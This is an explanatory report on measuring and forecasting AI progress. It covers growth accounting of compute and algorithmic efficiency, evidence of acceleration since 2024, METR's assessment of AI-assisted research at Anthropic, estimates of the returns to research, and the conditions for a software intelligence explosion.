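The two results measure different things, because a team trying to set a speed record can tune everything to one loss on one text, while nanochat had to match GPT-2 on a range of tasks. Training time also depends on engineering. Byrnes notes that in one contest to train a GPT-2-style model quickly, a 9% gain in 2024 came from an update to PyTorch, the software library that ran the training. Neither result is much evidence about frontier models, because GPT-2 is so small that methods whose benefits grow with scale have little effect on it.

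### The faster rise since 2024

Capabilities have since improved faster than in most of the period these comparisons cover. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI warns that ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the earlier rate is uncertain too.

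Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change more formally. It compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on the ECI, the time horizon and an index of math benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the tasks that recent reinforcement learning has emphasized. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too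 little to rule out a change in trend.

If compute kept growing at the same rate, growth accounting attributes this acceleration to a much faster gain in efficiency. Suppose the ECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which at first grows 13.5-fold a year, 4.5-fold from compute and threefold from efficiency. For the ECI to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 13.5², or 182-fold, a year. Efficiency would then have to grow 40-fold a year, and compute's share of progress would fall from 58% to 29%. Reasoning training may instead have changed how many ECI points a given amount of effective compute is worth, in which case this calculation exaggerates the gain in efficiency.

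Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also supports reasoning training as a cause. It measured the length of tasks that models can complete without writing out their reasoning. That horizon has grown about half as fast as METR's, and the two trends diverged after GPT-4.

The second comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which gives the pre-training loss of the company's models on held-out text that OpenAI chose. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A change of tokenizer after GPT-4 may have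 distorted the comparison, and OpenAI says its held-out text is a small sample.

The dates fit less well. A comment on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* says the faster trend began in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September, and that several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. Epoch AI gives a later date for the same measure, which shows that the data only loosely determine when the trend changed. Heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute at answer time also arrived within a few months of reasoning models, so the "reasoning" line may partly reflect those changes.

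A more basic objection is that the acceleration may come from the measuring scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 115 to 130. Researchers also design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the ECI and the time horizon could share a distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Redwood's comparison is less exposed to this problem because it concerns the gap between two ways of using the same kinds of models.

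### Reasoning training or AI-assisted research

The writer nostalgebraist argued in 2026 that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up once at each company, at different times. This pattern helps distinguish between the two main explanations. If each company adopted a better training method, its progress should speed up once and then continue at a new steady rate. If AI systems were speeding up the research that produces their successors, progress should keep accelerating as the systems improve.

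Anthropic's speed-up came later than OpenAI's first reasoning models. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the rate of progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. Adopting reasoning training therefore can't explain the timing by itself, though a later increase in the amount of such training could.

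Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, made the trend look especially steep. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several ordinary explanations. The result could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after lagging on the ECI. Anthropic could also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Such an increase would bring later progress forward without raising the long-run rate.

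METR then examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which counts against Todd's compute explanation for the period as a whole.

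METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called the figure very uncertain. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI help, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

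Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's data rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Public models alone were consistent with that reading, but the unreleased models that METR saw continued the faster trend. His reply doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's pattern of a single change in October 2025 to a new steady rate. That pattern would also give a factor of 1.9, and the interval is too wide to show whether the rate has kept rising since.

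The causes of progress could also have changed while its rate stayed steady. METR thinks that factors other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew afterward. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. METR adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the speed-up, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

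OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its pre-training loss that began in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that over the same months, the share of four- to eight-hour research tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. Most of that improvement came too late to have much influence on models OpenAI had already trained by the autumn.

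## How researchers and experiments produce better algorithms

Growth accounting takes each year's gain in training efficiency as given. Laboratories produce that gain with researchers, experiments and, increasingly, AI agents. Forecasting it requires the research production function, which relates the gain to these inputs.

### Returns to research

The standard version comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

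dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation with experiment compute in place of total research effort, R. A is again efficiency, and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling the effort less than doubles the progress. A positive β means ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β). This rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ·g_R = β·g_A, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives

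r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If efficiency has been growing steadily, an analyst can calculate r from the growth rates of efficiency and research effort, without knowing λ or β.

If effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. Suppose that λ and β are also 1 and that the laboratory then holds its effort constant. Efficiency keeps rising, but linearly, and after five years it has grown 6.5-fold instead of the 243-fold it would have reached if effort had kept tripling.

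Research effort has no natural unit, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate its growth by averaging the growth of staff, experiment compute and compute for AI agents, weighting each by its share of research spending. Suppose salaries take a third of the budget and experiments take the rest. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold, effort grows threefold. Efficiency growth is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If effort grows threefold, those estimates imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1.

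Karthik Tadepalli compares his own estimate of r with earlier ones in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Area of research | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli's estimate, mainly for the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

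Whether r is above 1 matters most if AI systems do all the research. With a fixed stock of chips, a laboratory that doubles efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows with efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. The tenth doubling takes about two months if r is 1.2, and more than two years if r is 0.8.

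Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, because progress speeds up without new chips or more human staff. Four of the five ranges in the table include values both above and below 1.

### The weight of compute in research

In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) estimated how much people and computing power each contribute to research. They studied 136 computer vision models and measured how far each one improved on the baseline models researchers used at the time. To measure the quality of each research team, they trained a neural network on about 49,000 machine learning papers to reduce authors' track records to a single number that predicted citations and journal rank.

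The elasticity of progress was 0.15 to 0.18 for compute and 0.28 to 0.30 for the quality-adjusted research team. At the higher figures, doubling compute speeds up progress by 13%, doubling the research team by 23%, and doubling both by 39%. With these elasticities, an organization that minimized its costs would spend about 35% of its research budget on compute. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of the budget.

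However, the compute figures in these data cover only the training of the published model, not the team's earlier experiments. A team can get a better score just by training a larger network, so part of the effect reflects the training production function.

Douglas and Verstyuk tested their lower, payroll-based weight for compute, 0.2, against several decades of data on computing power, staff and AI output. They adjusted only the overall level of each curve. The formula explained 88% of the variation in the number of papers, 93% for patents and 66% to 79% for measures of AI performance. They held AI's share of all computing constant, but note a sign that this share has risen. Nvidia's revenue equalled 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022.

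Douglas and Verstyuk's weight describes research organizations in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. The rule Douglas and Verstyuk applied to payrolls would then give compute a weight of about two thirds.

A survey at OpenAI points in the same direction. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, according to OpenAI. If the two losses are equally bad, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives

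a·ln 0.7 = (1−a)·ln 0.6

so the weight of compute, a, is 0.59. Either loss would cut research effort by 19%, which means that the agents raise it by about 23%. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they come from people who use both inputs every day.

Estimates of r, the returns to research, depend on the weight given to compute. If staff grows 1.6-fold a year and compute fourfold, research effort grows 1.9-fold a year with a weight of 0.2 and 2.7-fold with a weight of 0.59. The same progress in efficiency therefore implies a lower r with the higher weight.

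### Whether researchers can replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson tested this assumption and estimated values very close to 1, but their method uses an approximation that is most accurate when σ is near 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute can easily replace researchers, laboratories should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. For a laboratory that minimizes its costs,

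ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, L is labor, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its frontier model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers contribute nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

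The same purchases can support both results. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of compute falls tenfold, and the laboratory buys 100 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in compute, σ is ln 100/ln 10, or 2. But if the frontier model has also become 100 times as large, the laboratory can run no more frontier experiments per employee than before. Each experiment costs ten times as much, yet the laboratory hasn't replaced any with labor, so σ measured in frontier experiments is 0.

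The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments must grow with the frontier model. The first version is right if researchers can always test ideas at the same small scale, because cheaper chips then let them run more tests. The second is right if a useful test must be a fixed fraction of the frontier model's size, even if only a thousandth. Improvements that depend on scale are evidence for the second version, although the transformer's advantage was already visible in small runs. AI systems could also reduce the size of the tests needed by predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones than people need.

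The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every laboratory in every year. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which would mean that experiments used nine times as much compute as those runs, not a third as much. Assuming the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would distort both if the true ratio changed. The staff counts also include employees who do no research.

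The answer largely determines whether a software intelligence explosion is possible. Suppose AI systems can do everything that human researchers do, while compute for experiments stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for each case, given here with a as the weight of compute:

| Substitution between compute and labor | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
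| σ = 1 | (1−a)·r > 1 |
| σ below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

They consider the last condition implausible, because it would have allowed human researchers to cause an explosion without AI. The middle case depends on the weight of compute. If r is 1.5 and the weight is 0.2, progress accelerates, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is above 1. If the weight is 0.59, progress slows down, because 0.41 × 1.5 is about 0.62.

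### The feedback loop through capability

AI can speed up research before it replaces researchers. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, the loop from better algorithms to more capable models and back can sustain an acceleration by itself if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

r × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of log efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They set the last factor at 6.5, which is how much the ECI rises when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. This assumes that a gain in efficiency helps a model as much as the same gain in compute.

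For each ECI point to lead to another, it must add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Efficiency then also rises by about 15%, which is enough for the next point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this condition.

No one has directly measured the middle factor, the productivity gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. If the whole fourfold gain came with those 16 points, the gain per point is (ln 4)/16, or about 9%.

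At that strength, each one-point gain in ECI leads to a further gain of about 0.56 points. If the loop's strength stayed constant, a one-point gain from any other source would eventually grow to about 2.3 points (1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + …). The loop would amplify progress but could not keep it accelerating on its own.

The estimate of 9% is probably too high as an average for the period, because it relies on what employees said about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported productivity gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean 2% to 4% per point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point has been rising.

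The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, so the estimate of 9% would exceed it. But each ECI point would then take more effective compute. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year while compute grows 4.5-fold and efficiency tenfold, the last factor is 3.9 instead of 6.5, which raises the threshold to 12%, above the estimate.

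Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on how much laboratories spend running AI for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r.

METR later found that Anthropic's rate of progress had nearly doubled. This does not show which side of the threshold the company is on, because a loop below the threshold can also raise the rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but the evidence Anthropic withheld includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

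Tadepalli argues that a single measure of AI progress obscures the need for two kinds of improvement. AI systems must become able to do more kinds of research tasks, which he calls capability, and do more work per chip on those tasks, which he calls efficiency. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. Greater capability without greater efficiency spreads the same amount of AI labor across more tasks.

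He estimates capability from METR's time horizon. Given how task lengths vary in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. By his calculation, the returns to research are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

Both were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. His model leaves out experiment compute, so it can't show the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

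### Limits to working in parallel

In the research equation, a laboratory can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 times the effort makes progress 100 times as fast. Trammell (2026) considers this lack of a speed limit implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Two research teams that do the same work produce one set of ideas, so additional researchers help only if they can divide the work and combine the results.

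He proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a laboratory can use at once. What he calls parallelization technology raises this ceiling. One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. There are two main reasons for the ceiling:

- Some steps have to wait for earlier ones. If an improvement takes ten rounds of three-day experiments, each based on the last, it takes a month no matter how many chips the laboratory has. Faster chips would shorten the rounds, but more chips would not.
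- Researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they come up with different plans and learn from one another's results.

AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling greatly, but only once. However, copies of the same model tend to have the same biases, so a large team of them may explore fewer ideas than a small group of different people.

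If the ceiling rises as fast as research effort, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In this model, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient.

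There is little evidence on how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and amount of time, such as making a small language model train faster. Researchers could then see when additional agents start to duplicate work. Fixing the time would help separate duplication from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to frontier algorithms worth about a week of a professional's work, according to *Does AI speed up research?*. Running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The essay compares agents to robots that pick apples cheaply but can reach only the low branches. If that comparison is right, better coordination won't be enough, because additional copies can't find the harder improvements either.

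### AI agents as research labor

Agents can do some research tasks better than others, according to OpenAI's figures for 2026. By October, they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The table combines success rates from OpenAI's November report with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

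| Type of work | Estimated success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

A complete experiment needs several of these tasks. If an agent had to build an environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyze the results, its chance of completing all four steps would be 0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58, or about 5%, assuming the steps are independent and nobody corrects its mistakes. In practice, researchers step in when an agent fails, so the weakest steps determine how much human time an experiment still takes.

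Agent labor has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in June, OpenAI's agents still worked fewer hours than its research staff. The Russian report puts the later figure at 5.7 agent-workdays (eight hours of continuous running each) per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. These figures show how much researchers used agents, but not how much useful work the agents produced.

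Most of the ideas still came from people. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. Agent use and the supply of compute had both increased, so the record does not show whether agents can make up for a shortage of compute.

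Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizon. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied. His comparison is good evidence that messy research work is harder for agents than benchmark tasks of the same length. It is weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving, because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models got better.

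### Slower growth in compute

If algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested how much this changes when progress also depends on researchers' labor. They gave labor a weight of 0.67 in research, set r at 0.95 and assumed that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute cuts the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%.

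Simple growth accounting predicts a smaller loss, because it assumes efficiency keeps improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to ln 4 + ln 3.5, or 1.39 + 1.25 = 2.64. If compute grew only twofold a year, the sum would fall by 0.69, or 26%.

| Algorithmic progress after compute growth halves | Fall in growth of the time horizon | Doubling time, if it was 7 months before |
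|---|---|---|
| Slows in proportion to compute | 50% | 14 months |
| Slows, but staff keeps growing | 45% | 12.7 months |
| Continues at its old rate | 26% | 9.5 months |

Faster growth in research labor would reduce the loss. If labor from people and agents combined grew tenfold each year and compute had been growing fourfold, the formula that includes researchers would give a loss of 28%. But agents also run on chips, so a slowdown in compute would probably slow the growth of agent labor too.

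Whitfill and colleagues applied their main model to OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under this forecast, AI agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delays would be longer if the benefit of training compute shrinks at large scales, as their data weakly suggest. In that case, a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

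These dates start from a doubling time of about seven months. METR's newer data, which Tadepalli uses, show the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, so the dates are probably too late. The model also assumes that labor can't replace experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's first estimate is right and the two are strong substitutes, a shortage of chips for experiments would slow algorithmic progress much less.
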